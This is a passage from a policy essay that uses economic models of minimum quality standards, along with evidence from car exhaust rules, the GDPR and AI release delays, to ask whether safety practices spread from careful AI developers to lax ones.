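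The row on general-purpose models matters most for the two tiers and was the most speculative. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for such models, and EU governments were still discussing whether to add some. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the final Act will become a world standard, because much of it sets procedures and leaves the details open, the risks of AI are less well understood than those of data protection, and the AI market may not end up with a few large companies that can apply one standard everywhere. Crum expects governments to watch each other and copy selectively, with the EU also copying from others. This too is a prediction, and the record on cars, privacy and AI is a better guide to what companies do.

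### When a company keeps one standard

Suppose a company already sells a version of its product that meets the strict rules. It will sell the same version in a lax market when

C − S < D

C is the extra cost of complying in the lax market, S is the profit on any sales gained there by complying, and D is the cost of running two versions. If buyers in the lax market like the compliant version less, S is negative.

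This is a shortened form of Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality. The one-off cost of meeting the strict rules doesn't appear in it, because the company has to pay that cost to stay in the strict market whatever it does elsewhere. An expensive safety test can therefore spread as easily as a cheap one. The one-off cost matters earlier, when the company decides whether to sell in the strict market at all.

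Two made-up cases show how much depends on D. In the first, the strict market requires that a model be unable to explain how to make a virus more dangerous. The company meets this requirement by removing the relevant material before training, so a second version would need its own training run. In the second case, the company blocks dangerous requests with a separate filter program, which it can switch off for customers in a given country. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars a year.

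| | Trained into the model | Filter around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra running cost in the lax market (C) | 0 | 15 |
| Profit gained from cautious buyers | 10 | 7 |
| Profit lost from buyers who find the product less useful | 30 | 12 |
| Net profit on sales (S) | −20 | −5 |
| C − S | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of two versions (D) | 120 | 1 |
| Cheaper choice | One version everywhere | Filter off in the lax market |

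Complying in the lax market costs the company $20 million in both cases. In the first case, it complies only because a second model would cost six times as much. In the second, it saves $19 million by switching the filter off, but it would leave the filter on if cautious buyers brought in more than $26 million instead of $7 million.

The size of the lax market also matters, because C and S grow with the number of customers there while D stays roughly the same. If the lax market were seven times as large, complying there would cost $140 million in the first case, and the company would do better to train a second model.

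### Which safeguards travel

Safeguards that a developer builds in early should therefore spread further than those it adds at the end. Siegmann and Anderljung call the point where two versions of a product diverge a fork, and an early fork costs more because the company has to do every later step twice. Tesla forked very late when European rules on driver assistance changed. It used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

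Many of the refusals trained into AI models are in between. Developers often add them by training a finished model a little further, so a second version without them wouldn't need a new full training run. The company would still have to test and maintain both versions. If avoiding a second full run brought D down to $15 million in the first case above, the company would split the product.

Anthropic split Fable from Mythos to separate vetted customers from the public. A company that can vary safeguards by customer could probably also vary them by country at little extra cost.

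Safeguards that need people are harder to extend. By one 2021 estimate, Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and the number needed rises almost in proportion to the number of users. Human review of suspicious requests and customer vetting also need more staff as users increase, so a company has a reason to limit them to places that require them.

Assurance itself is more likely to spread. A test of a model's weights costs the same whether the company sells the model in one country or a hundred, and the results are valid wherever the company uses those weights. If a test done for European regulators reveals a danger, the company may also feel obliged to fix it elsewhere, partly because an American court could ask why it didn't. However, Siegmann and Anderljung mention that some companies might keep their products separate so that faults found in Europe would not count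 against them at home.

Open-weight models are hard to split into regional versions because anyone can copy the files across a border. A developer that wants such a model to meet European rules more or less has to meet them everywhere. But users can remove the safeguards cheaply, so the test results and documents will spread more reliably than the protections they describe.

### Routes that need no law

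Safety practices can also spread because one developer sees another succeed with them. Vogel and Kagan describe a "demonstration effect", in which a firm that meets a strict standard proves that others could meet it at reasonable cost. If a careful AI developer gives outside testers four weeks with a new model and still launches on time, its competitors can no longer say that such testing is impractical, though they might still decide not to pay for it.

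Buyers can apply more pressure. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a company that uses a general-purpose model to summarise job applicants' answers. Under the draft Act, the company would have to document how its system was trained, which it couldn't do without the model developer's help. It could require that help in the contract, and the developer could charge more for it. Because the demand comes from a customer, it can affect a developer in a country with no such law.

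Buyers with no legal duties may also want proof of safety, because they usually can't judge a model's safety themselves, even after using it. When quality is this hard to judge, sellers compete on what buyers can see, such as price, and the better sellers may leave the market. A trusted mark can prevent that. The CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, already serves as a sign of quality in Australia and New Zealand. A similar mark for AI would increase S in the formula and could keep even an easily removed filter switched on.

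Strict norms are easier to copy when staff move between companies and companies publish their methods. An engineer who has run dangerous-capability tests at one company can set them up at the next, and a company that publishes its tests saves others the work of inventing them. Employees can also press for higher standards from inside, as workers at large technology companies have done over other issues. The chemical industry offers a partial precedent. According to research that Vogel and Kagan review, American multinationals promoted a voluntary code of environmental responsibility among firms in Mexico and Brazil. But those multinationals had factories in those countries, whereas a small AI developer may have no contact with the high tier beyond reading its papers.

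Anthropic has argued for a more ambitious version of this idea, which it calls a "race to the top". *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* explains how the company's first safety framework, published in 2023, was meant to produce one. The framework required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its safety work. It could resume once it solved the safety problem, so a company that wanted to build the next model would have a commercial reason to do the safety work first. Anthropic hoped that if all the leading laboratories adopted such a system, "competitive incentives" would be "directly channeled into solving safety problems".

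The second part of the argument is about how other companies would come to adopt the system. Anthropic argues that a company that is both safe and commercially successful attracts customers and talented staff and shows regulators what is possible, which gives its rivals reasons to copy it. The careful company has to stay near the front of the field for this to work, since few would imitate a developer whose precautions had made it irrelevant.

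The first part is sound, but it applies only to companies that have already accepted the rule. A laboratory without such a framework can train its next model whether or not it has solved any safety problems, and it gains time while a careful competitor pauses. So the race to the top depends on the second part, and the test of that is whether other developers' frameworks changed what they did. The incentive is also only as strong as the commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments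 related to competitors.

### Developers with nothing to lose

The main objection is that the pressure falls on firms that want something from the strict market, and many low-tier developers may not. The Brussels effect needs a company that would rather comply than lose its European sales. The EU has very little to threaten a developer with if it has no European sales, and the formula for keeping one standard doesn't apply because the developer has no compliant version to extend to other markets.

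Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that the effect was less likely to reach China, because its dominant technology companies mostly did not operate abroad and the few that did already had separate products for foreign markets. Chinese models have since gained many users abroad, but companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash downloaded them for free, which gave the developers no foreign income that a regulator could put at risk. Free downloads also weaken pressure from buyers, because a company without a contract has no terms under which to ask for test results and can only choose a different model.

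The objection is weaker where the developer also sells access to its models from its own servers, or hopes to, because paying customers can make demands and it has a reputation to protect with future ones. A large company that builds a product on a free model may also need evidence of safety for its own regulators. If the developer won't supply it, the company can test the model itself. Some of the high tier's practice would then reach low-tier models through the firms that use them, even if the developers changed nothing.

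## The case that the tiers stay apart unless the floor moves

Low-tier developers who have little reason to copy careful developers may also have little effect on them. The two tiers could then coexist for years, each with its own customers, until someone raises the floor. The theory behind this view comes from economists who study products of different quality. In their models, precautions cost money but some buyers will pay for them, whereas in the racing models precautions slow a developer down and earn it nothing.

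### Why sellers choose different qualities

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. Price comes last because it is the easiest to change. If two firms offer the same quality, every buyer takes the cheaper product, so the firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If the qualities differ, richer buyers pay more for the better product, the rest take the cheaper one, and both firms profit. So one firm offers the best quality it can and the other chooses to offer something worse, even though better quality would cost it nothing.

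Both firms also earn more when the better product improves, because a wider quality gap weakens price competition. The market may support only two firms. When the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, a third firm stays out because its entry would leave all three with no profit.

This gives a careful AI developer a reason not to cut its testing to the level of an open-weight rival, since it would then be charging for roughly what customers can download for free. An open-weight developer that paid for the same testing as the careful one would be leaving a low-cost market to compete in a high-cost one.

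But the argument works only if buyers care about assurance. Capability doesn't reliably separate the tiers, because Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly outscored the leading closed models at its launch. If buyers looked only at benchmark scores, the products would seem nearly identical, and the theory would predict a price war.

### A floor moves both sellers

Suppose a government sets a minimum quality between what the low seller and the high seller offer. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that the high seller raises its quality too, even though it already complies. The minimum pushes the low seller's quality closer to the high seller's, which intensifies price competition, so the high seller raises its own quality to regain some distance.

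The standard example has two sellers, with qualities h (high) and l (low). Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each buyer buys one unit or nothing, and gains t times the quality minus the price from buying. A seller pays s²/2 once to develop a quality of s, and nothing more to serve each customer. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) solves the model for any cost level and range of tastes.

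Call the prices P (high) and p (low). A buyer with taste (P − p)/(h − l) is indifferent between the two products, and a buyer with taste p/l is indifferent between the low product and nothing. Buyers above (P − p)/(h − l) therefore choose the high product, and those between the two values choose the low one. Given the other's price, each seller earns most at

P = (h − l + p)/2 and p = Pl/(2h).

Solving these together gives

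P = 2h(h − l)/(4h − l) and p = l(h − l)/(4h − l).

Both prices fall to zero as l approaches h, which is the price war between identical products.

The high seller's revenue, its price times its number of buyers, is 4h²(h − l)/(4h − l)². It raises its quality until a little more would add as much to cost as to revenue, which happens when

4(4h² − 3hl + 2l²) = (4h − l)³.

The low seller's condition is h²(4h − 7l)/(4h − l)³ = l. Solving it together with the high seller's condition gives h = 0.253 and l = 0.048. With a floor of 0.08, the low seller moves up to l = 0.08. Only the high seller's condition still applies, and h rises to about 0.260.

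If the high seller had kept its quality at 0.253, its price would have dropped from 0.108 to 0.094. A small improvement from there would add 0.260 in revenue and 0.253 in cost per unit of quality, so the seller profits by improving. At the new quality, its price is 0.097.

| | No floor | Floor of 0.08 | Floor of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
| Low quality | 0.048 | 0.080 | Seller leaves |
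| High price | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| Low price | 0.010 | 0.015 | – |
| Buyers of high quality | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| Buyers of low quality | 26% | 27% | – |
| Buyers of neither | 21% | 19% | 50% |
| High seller's profit | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| Low seller's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 | – |

The floor of 0.08 raises the low seller's quality by 66% but the high seller's by only 2.5%. Buyers gain because both products are better and cost less for their quality. Both sellers earn less, although a floor just above 0.048 would slightly raise the low seller's profit.

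The high seller hardly reacts to a worse rival either. If the low seller's quality fell to zero, the high seller would cut its own from 0.253 to 0.250, about 1%. It would also choose 0.250 if it had no rival, so the low tier's presence slightly raises the high tier's quality. These small effects are the best theoretical support for the tiers staying apart, though they depend on the cost formula.

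If the floor is above about 0.096, the low-quality seller can no longer cover its costs and leaves. With no rival to differentiate itself from, the remaining seller lowers its quality to 0.250 and raises its price, and half of all buyers go without. The seller's profit is 28% higher than with no floor, which gives some support to critics who suspect established AI firms of wanting regulation for their own benefit.

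A floor can also drive out the high seller. In Lutz's main example, the high seller's costs are one and a half times the low seller's, and with the cost formula used here their qualities are 0.171 and 0.043. With a floor of about 0.086, the low seller can no longer profit as the lower-quality firm, so it raises its quality to 0.250. The former high seller then can't survive at any quality, even though it was already well above the floor. A low-tier AI developer with cheap engineers and computing might respond to a strict floor in the same way.

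Sellers can also influence the floor. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell found that if a high-quality seller commits to a quality level before the government sets the minimum standard, the government sets a weaker one. The frameworks that careful AI developers published before any law required them could have had this effect, even if nobody intended it.

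American child care offers a real-world comparison. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, tracked centres and local markets as states changed their rules. Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones. This fits a model in which some low-quality sellers leave and the others improve. It is weaker evidence for Ronnen's more surprising claim that sellers already above the standard also improve, because average quality could rise without that.

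### When a floor lowers the top

Other models predict that the high seller will lower its quality. In Garella (2003), *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, buyers also have favourite brands, so two equally good products can both make money. The high seller therefore does not need a quality gap to protect its price, and improves its product mainly to win customers. When a floor makes the rival better, the high seller has fewer customers to pay for each improvement, so it improves less.

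In Garella's model, the high seller's quality is (3t − l)/(9t − 1), where l is the low seller's quality and t is now the strength of brand preferences. If t = 1 and quality costs the low seller twice as much to develop, then without a floor the high seller's quality is 0.356 and the low seller's is 0.156. A floor of 0.25 lowers the high seller's quality to 0.344. Average quality still rises in this example, but Garella shows that it can fall, most likely when the high seller had a large share of the market.

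The effect of a floor also depends on how many firms there are and whether they compete on price or quantity. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, describes a 1998 model by Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. In that model, a floor raises the bottom and middle qualities and lowers the top one. In Pezzino's own version, the firms choose how much to sell instead of what to charge, which softens competition. The floor then lowers the middle quality and raises the top one, but only by about 0.012 for each unit added at the bottom. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that when two firms compete on quantity, even a mild floor reduces total welfare.

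Ronnen's assumptions fit AI developers poorly, because there are more than two developers and they have loyal customers. But the high seller's response is small in all these examples, whichever direction it takes. The low tier improves much more, so these economic models give little reason to forgo that improvement for fear of how the high tier will respond.

### When buyers cannot see quality

The worked example assumes that all buyers can see both qualities before buying, that sellers obey the floor, and that a product affects only its buyer. Ronnen points out that the case for a floor is stronger when a product's safety also protects other people. A company that chooses an unchecked model because it is cheap doesn't pay for the harm the model does to strangers.

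Hidden quality is the bigger problem for AI, since better sellers may leave a market where buyers can't recognise them. The high tier can survive if buyers learn a product's quality by using it, which is the case studied in *Quality Diversity and Prices in Markets for Experience Goods* (Orosel and Zauner, 2011). A seller that secretly cuts quality saves money until its customers notice and leave, so honesty pays only if keeping them is worth at least as much as the savings. Suppose cheating saves $100,000 a year, buyers notice after one year, and their future business is worth ten times the yearly profit on it. That yearly profit must then be at least $10,000. If buyers needed five years to notice, cheating would save $500,000 and the yearly profit would have to be at least $50,000.

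High-quality goods must therefore sell for well above their cost. Orosel and Zauner cite American organic soybeans in 2006, which cost up to $6.20 a bushel more to produce than ordinary ones but sold for $9.16 more. They also show that for many kinds of buyers only the lowest and highest possible qualities will be on sale, which is another reason to expect two tiers with little between them.

Their theory applies better to everyday AI failures than to rare ones. A company will soon notice if its chatbot gives customers wrong refund information. But it could use a model for years without learning whether the developer had properly tested the model's ability to help make biological weapons, and during that time the developer would lose no customers for skipping the test.

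A floor can help in a market like this even if every seller already exceeds it. In one of Garella's examples, buyers are unsure how good a new firm's product is. The floor rules out the worst possibilities, so buyers expect more of the new firm. The new firm then raises its quality, and the established high-quality seller lowers its own. When buyers are equally unsure about both firms, the same kind of floor can raise both qualities.

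Certificates may do better than a floor when few buyers can judge quality. *Certification and Minimum Quality Standards when Some Consumers are Uninformed* (Buehler and Schuett, 2012) compares the two. A floor makes products more alike, which increases price competition and can keep new firms out. A certificate places no requirement on low-quality sellers and lets a high-quality seller prove that its product is better, so it can recover its costs. If few buyers are informed, firms will accept even a demanding certificate. An outside audit at one of the higher AI Assurance Levels could serve as such a certificate, which would widen the gap between the tiers and make the high tier more secure.

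### Rules for the companies that adapt models

The models discussed so far assume that each product comes from a single company, but AI products often come from two. A provider trains a general model, and an adapter turns it into something like a legal assistant or a booking service. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a floor that applies only to the adapter can make the final product less safe.

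In the simplest version of their model, only safety brings in revenue. The companies first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then builds in some safety, and the adapter adds more. Each pays the square of the amount it adds. If they split the revenue equally and every other parameter is 1, each adds 0.25, the final safety level is 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires adapters' products to reach a safety level of 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, and the rule lowers it to 0.4. Without the rule, a provider that did no safety work would end up with a product at 0.25, since the adapter adds 0.25 whatever level it starts from. With the rule, the adapter has to bring the product up to 0.4 by itself, so the provider can do no safety work and collect half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than it made before. The adapter's profit drops to 0.04, but that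 is still better than giving up the product.

In this example, any adapter-only floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and floors somewhat above 0.5 raise it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor will lower safety no matter how the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share.

Floors on both companies can avoid the problem. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't achieve this with a simple promise, because once the provider had done its part, the adapter would gain by doing less than it had agreed, and the provider would know that in advance.

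Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found that a safety floor does not backfire in a model with one provider and several competing adapters. The adapters lose money when their products cause accidents, so each spends on safety until further spending would cost more than it saves. If that point is a safety level of 0.5 and the provider has reached 0.2, the adapter adds the remaining 0.3. A floor of 0.4 changes nothing, because the adapter already exceeds it. A floor above 0.5 raises safety, and the provider never responds by doing less.

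The most important difference between the models is how adapters respond to a careless provider. In Laufer and colleagues' model, adapters add a set amount of safety work, so the provider's neglect lowers the final safety level until a floor forces them to make up for it. In Tsoy's model, adapters make up for the neglect without a floor, as long as the provider's work falls short of their target. The timing of payment also matters. Laufer and colleagues' provider has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides how much safety work to do, while Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees afterwards and can charge more for a safer model. Competition between adapters probably matters less than these assumptions, because in Tsoy's model no adapter's safety spending depends on what its rivals spend.

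Which model fits better depends on the danger. An adapter can probably correct a tendency to give bad legal advice by training the model on its own examples, but it would struggle to remove weapon-building knowledge that the model picked up in its original training. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so that result offers little reassurance about the dangers that safety frameworks mostly address.

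Even in Laufer and colleagues' formulas, a floor on adapters doesn't backfire for free open-weight models. A developer that receives none of the adapter's revenue has no commercial reason to add safety, so the floor can't remove one. With the same numbers as before, the adapter keeps all the revenue and reaches 0.5 by itself, so a floor of 0.4 makes no difference. A weak adapter-only rule is more dangerous for paid models, including those in the high tier. The American state laws avoid this danger by placing their duties on large developers.

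### Leaving the low tier in place

Some defenders of open-weight models hold a practical version of this view. They think the tiers meet different needs, and they would rather set conditions on dangerous models than close the low tier. A small firm can sort invoices with a cheap model it controls, while a hospital can pay for one with more evidence behind it.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues on commercial grounds that if customers keep paying for the most capable models, free ones are little threat to the companies that make them, and that if customers leave, they have decided the extra capability isn't worth the price. This is a fair answer to a developer that wants protection from competition, but it is less convincing on safety. Customers can decide whether they need a more capable model, but they have much less reason to weigh risks that fall on other people.

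*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is neutral about open weights and opposes spending political effort on an immediate ban. It argues that the best closed models are about six months ahead, so if they were safe and open ones weren't, the closed models would give people six months to prepare. Barry's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity is similar, but Raschka's estimate for general ability is only about three months. The argument also depends on closed models being safe, and the same post says nobody yet knows how to align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend).

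A floor based on capability would leave most of the low tier alone. A developer could release a weak model without testing it much, but a model that might help with serious cyberattacks would have to pass an outside evaluation first. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also reject a simple choice between open and closed models, partly because open-weight models help researchers and widen access to powerful tools. Developers can't recall released weights, so an evaluation is much more useful before release than after.

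The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes a bargain along these lines. American laboratories want an exemption from competition law to cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. This would raise assurance in the low tier by adding better-checked models to it. In the worked example, a better low product also lowers prices, which may be one reason the laboratories would want something in exchange.

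Such a floor is hard to set for open-weight models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, developers have no shared standards for deciding when to release one, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of such models with the safeguards deliberately removed. A floor that only required models to refuse dangerous requests would do little against people who use those versions. Evaluators would have to test what a model can do with its refusals removed, and any model too dangerous in that state would have to stay closed.

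An American floor can't easily bind a Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away, but it could bind the companies that run those weights for American customers. According to the Manhattan Institute's brief, these include Amazon, Microsoft, and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks. A rule for hosts would cover much ordinary business use of Chinese models, but not someone who downloads a model to their own hardware to misuse it.

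## Do strict rules reach products sold under lax ones? Cars, privacy and AI

A country can't easily enforce a minimum standard on developers elsewhere, so it matters whether strict rules spread beyond the places that pass them. Researchers can check whether other governments have copied a rule by reading their laws, but they have to examine products to see whether companies have chosen to follow it in other markets. Car exhaust rules, which gave the California effect its name, have the longest record, and there are good studies of both kinds of spread. For privacy, most of the evidence is about companies, and for AI there is only a little evidence of either kind so far.

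### Exporters and exhaust limits

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, tested whether developing countries that sell cars to strict markets adopt stricter exhaust limits at home. They graded up to 147 countries from 0 (no limits or weak ones) to 4 (limits as strict as the EU's Euro 4 standard). For each country, they multiplied the value of its car and car-part exports to each destination by that destination's grade, then added up the results. A country that sold $2 billion of cars to a grade-4 market and $1 billion to a grade-1 market would score 9. They separately measured how much foreign companies had invested in each country's car industry.

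In 2008, countries with higher export scores had stricter limits, even after Perkins and Neumayer allowed for income and the number of cars on the road. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much countries typically differ) in the export score increased the odds of being a grade stricter by 90%, which would turn an even chance into a 66% chance. The same rise in foreign investment increased the odds by 45%, which would turn an even chance into 59%. When the researchers also allowed for each economy's general openness to trade and investment, only exports still had a clear effect.

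Countries that export many cars may differ from others in ways that these controls miss, so Perkins and Neumayer also followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and looked only at changes within each one. When a country's export score rose, its own limits tended to tighten the following year. Foreign investment had no visible effect in this test, but the data had so many gaps that the result means little.

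Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied an earlier step, the first limits strict enough to require a catalytic converter. Only the United States and Japan had adopted such limits by 1976. By 2000, 46 countries had them, and by 2009, 67 did, 36 of them developing countries. No country outside the EU had an international duty to adopt them.

Saikawa used yearly data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000 to estimate what made countries more likely to adopt such limits. In any one year, only about 1% of the countries without them did so. A country that sent all its car exports to markets with limits had about six times the odds of adopting them as a similar country that sent none there. Countries with a weak position in their export markets were also more likely to adopt limits. Saikawa attributes this to their carmakers fitting catalytic converters to stand out from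 competitors and then wanting a national rule. Foreign aid made no measurable difference, and neither did pollution from local traffic, for which Saikawa had only a rough proxy.

Adopting the limits also seems to have helped car exports. In a second analysis, of trade between pairs of countries, car exports were about twice as high when both countries had limits as when only the exporter did. This difference did not appear when Saikawa looked at developing countries alone.

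Neither statistical test measured lobbying by companies, which Vogel's theory depends on, and governments might simply imitate their trading partners. The history gives the theory some support. In the 1970s Germany and Britain, both large car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the idea. In the 1980s Germany pressed the European Community for stricter limits, which was easier because German carmakers already built cars for the American market that could meet them. In interviews in China, Saikawa found that carmakers with the necessary technology had lobbied for the European limits, which the government adopted in 2000 over strong opposition from other domestic firms.

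These carmakers had good reasons to lobby instead of just selling the cleaner car at home. It cost more to build, so they would have lost customers to cheaper rivals. Advanced engines also need cleaner fuel, and oil refiners mostly upgrade only when a government makes them. A careful AI developer also has higher costs than its rivals, but it doesn't have to wait for another industry to upgrade, because a well-tested model runs on the same servers as an untested one.

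The evidence is weaker for rules about how companies make things. Fredriksson and Millimet's *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (2002) compared spending on pollution control across American states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". Much of that spending goes on cleaning up factories, which customers in other states never see. Perkins and Neumayer likewise limit their conclusion to product standards and consider a race to the bottom more plausible for production methods. Most safety testing of AI models is closer to a production method.

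Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, tracked patents from 1992 to 2007 for technology used to meet exhaust rules. More of these patents crossed a border when the two countries' limits became more alike, while the strictness of a country's limits mattered little in itself. This suggests that a lax country gets the technology mainly as it tightens its own limits.

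### A Japanese subsidy that changed American cars

In the studies of exhaust limits, governments changed their laws. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) tests whether companies extend a policy to products sold elsewhere on their own, using a subsidy that Japan introduced in 2009. Buyers received roughly $700 to $1,500 towards a new car if it beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. Japanese carmakers sold some of their Japanese models in the United States, where the subsidy didn't apply, along with other models that they didn't sell in Japan. The paper compares these two groups of cars in the US market from 2003 to 2019.

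The groups had followed similar trends before the subsidy. Afterwards, the fuel economy of the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65% in the United States, relative to the others. In Japan, the same models improved by 25.2%. The American improvement was about a third as large, even though the US government had not asked for it. Americans buy more of these cars and drive them much further, so the estimated saving in carbon dioxide was larger in the United States, at 1.49 million tons a year compared with 0.34 million in Japan.

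The spillover was greater for models that a company built mostly in one place, and for models whose Japanese and American versions already had similar fuel economy. The one-standard formula predicts this, because maintaining two versions costs more when they share much of their design. Where a company had already separated the versions, it could improve the Japanese car without changing the American one.

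American carmakers also sold some models in both countries, but they sold very few cars in Japan. The fuel economy of the cars they sold in the United States didn't measurably change in response to the policy. These carmakers are the closest parallel in the car industry to an AI developer with almost no European revenue.

The result probably overstates what a safety rule would achieve. American drivers save money with a more efficient car, so the improvement was worth something to them even without the subsidy. A buyer who uses an AI model to sort invoices gains much less from knowing that the developer tested whether it would help with biological weapons.

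### California's rules lose their protection

California can set its own car rules only because federal law has, since 1967, let it ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver from the national limits. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt identical rules. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* describes the influence this gave California. The first federal limits borrowed heavily from the state's own. In 1988 California required new cars to carry equipment that monitors their emissions, two years before Congress required it nationwide. By May 2025 the EPA had granted more than 100 waivers, and 17 other states and the District of Columbia followed at least some of California's standards. The states that did so accounted for about 40% of new cars and other light vehicles.

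In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three recent waivers as "rules", which meant Congress could repeal them by a simple majority. Congress did so in May. According to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025), one waiver had let California require electric vehicles to make up 35% of new cars in 2026 and 100% in 2035. The other two mainly concerned trucks. The president signed the repeal on 12 June, and eleven states sued the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States*.

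The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, one dating from 2009, and argued that earlier administrations had broken the law by not sending them (EPA, 2026). Judge Beryl Howell disagreed in September and granted California a preliminary injunction, partly because the waivers stated that they were not rules. Senior Republican senators asked an appeals court in November to reverse the decision, but the Senate had by then effectively run out of time to vote on a repeal (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The case about the 2025 repeal was still open.

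Vogel's exporters lobbied lax governments to match a strict one, but before the 2025 repeal, Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief from the strict government's rules. Cost probably explains much of the difference. A catalytic converter was an extra part in a car that people already wanted to buy, whereas the 2035 target would have ended sales of new petrol cars. A company that finds a rule too expensive can sell two versions, leave the market or try to get the rule repealed. Saikawa found that no country had ever withdrawn its first set of exhaust limits, so such reversals are unusual. But American state laws on AI face the same risk, because Congress can override them.

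### Privacy: one policy, different rights

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. Studies appear to disagree about whether it changed how companies treat people outside the EU, mostly because they measured different things.

The evidence about companies' conduct comes from Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. Web pages often make a visitor's browser contact other companies, such as advertisers and firms that measure traffic. Peukert and colleagues counted these contacts on more than 110,000 websites for twelve months before the GDPR took effect and six months after. The number fell substantially, including on websites that the law didn't bind. Less popular websites changed the most.

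This is strong evidence that something changed, but it is less clear that the GDPR caused all of it. Public anger about data had grown that spring, after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from Facebook users. If websites everywhere cut back at once, it is hard to find an unaffected group for comparison. Six months is also a short time, and some sites may have removed trackers while they waited to see how regulators would act.

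The legal scholars Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler (2024) studied what companies promise by reading and hand-coding the privacy policies on their American and European websites. Three-quarters of the companies used the same policy on both sites. This fits the theory that companies extend EU terms because following different standards in different parts of one firm is expensive.

Jens Frankenreiter's *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* (2022) gives less hope that strict rules spread. It compared the terms that online services offered to EU and American users and found that they differed.

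A company can use the same privacy policy everywhere and still treat people differently. Suppose a retailer posts one policy on both its European and American websites, and the policy lets only EU residents have their data deleted on request. A researcher comparing the two documents would find no difference, even though American customers lack the right to deletion. The finding that most companies share a policy is therefore compatible with Frankenreiter's, unless someone takes a shared policy as proof that American users received European rights.

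The costs also differ. Removing a tracker from a page's basic design affects every visitor, and restoring it just for Americans takes extra work. Handling each deletion request takes staff time, so a company saves money by offering deletion only to Europeans, which it can do by adding a sentence. The GDPR seems to have spread further in the parts of a website that all users share than in the rights each user has to claim.

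### AI models that reach Europe late

A company that doesn't want to apply a strict rule everywhere can also delay its product in the strict market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

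GovAI used public sources to judge the main cause of 68 delays and non-releases. It tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially the rules on training with personal data. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Models that handle images, audio or video had more problems than text-only models.

Euronews (2026) reports that technology companies also blame the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for launching services late. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law outside data protection had delayed a language model. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and weren't enforceable until August 2026, after the study ended.

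The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the UK had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applied to language models. A government that copied the EU's law but not the way its regulators apply it might therefore see companies behave quite differently.

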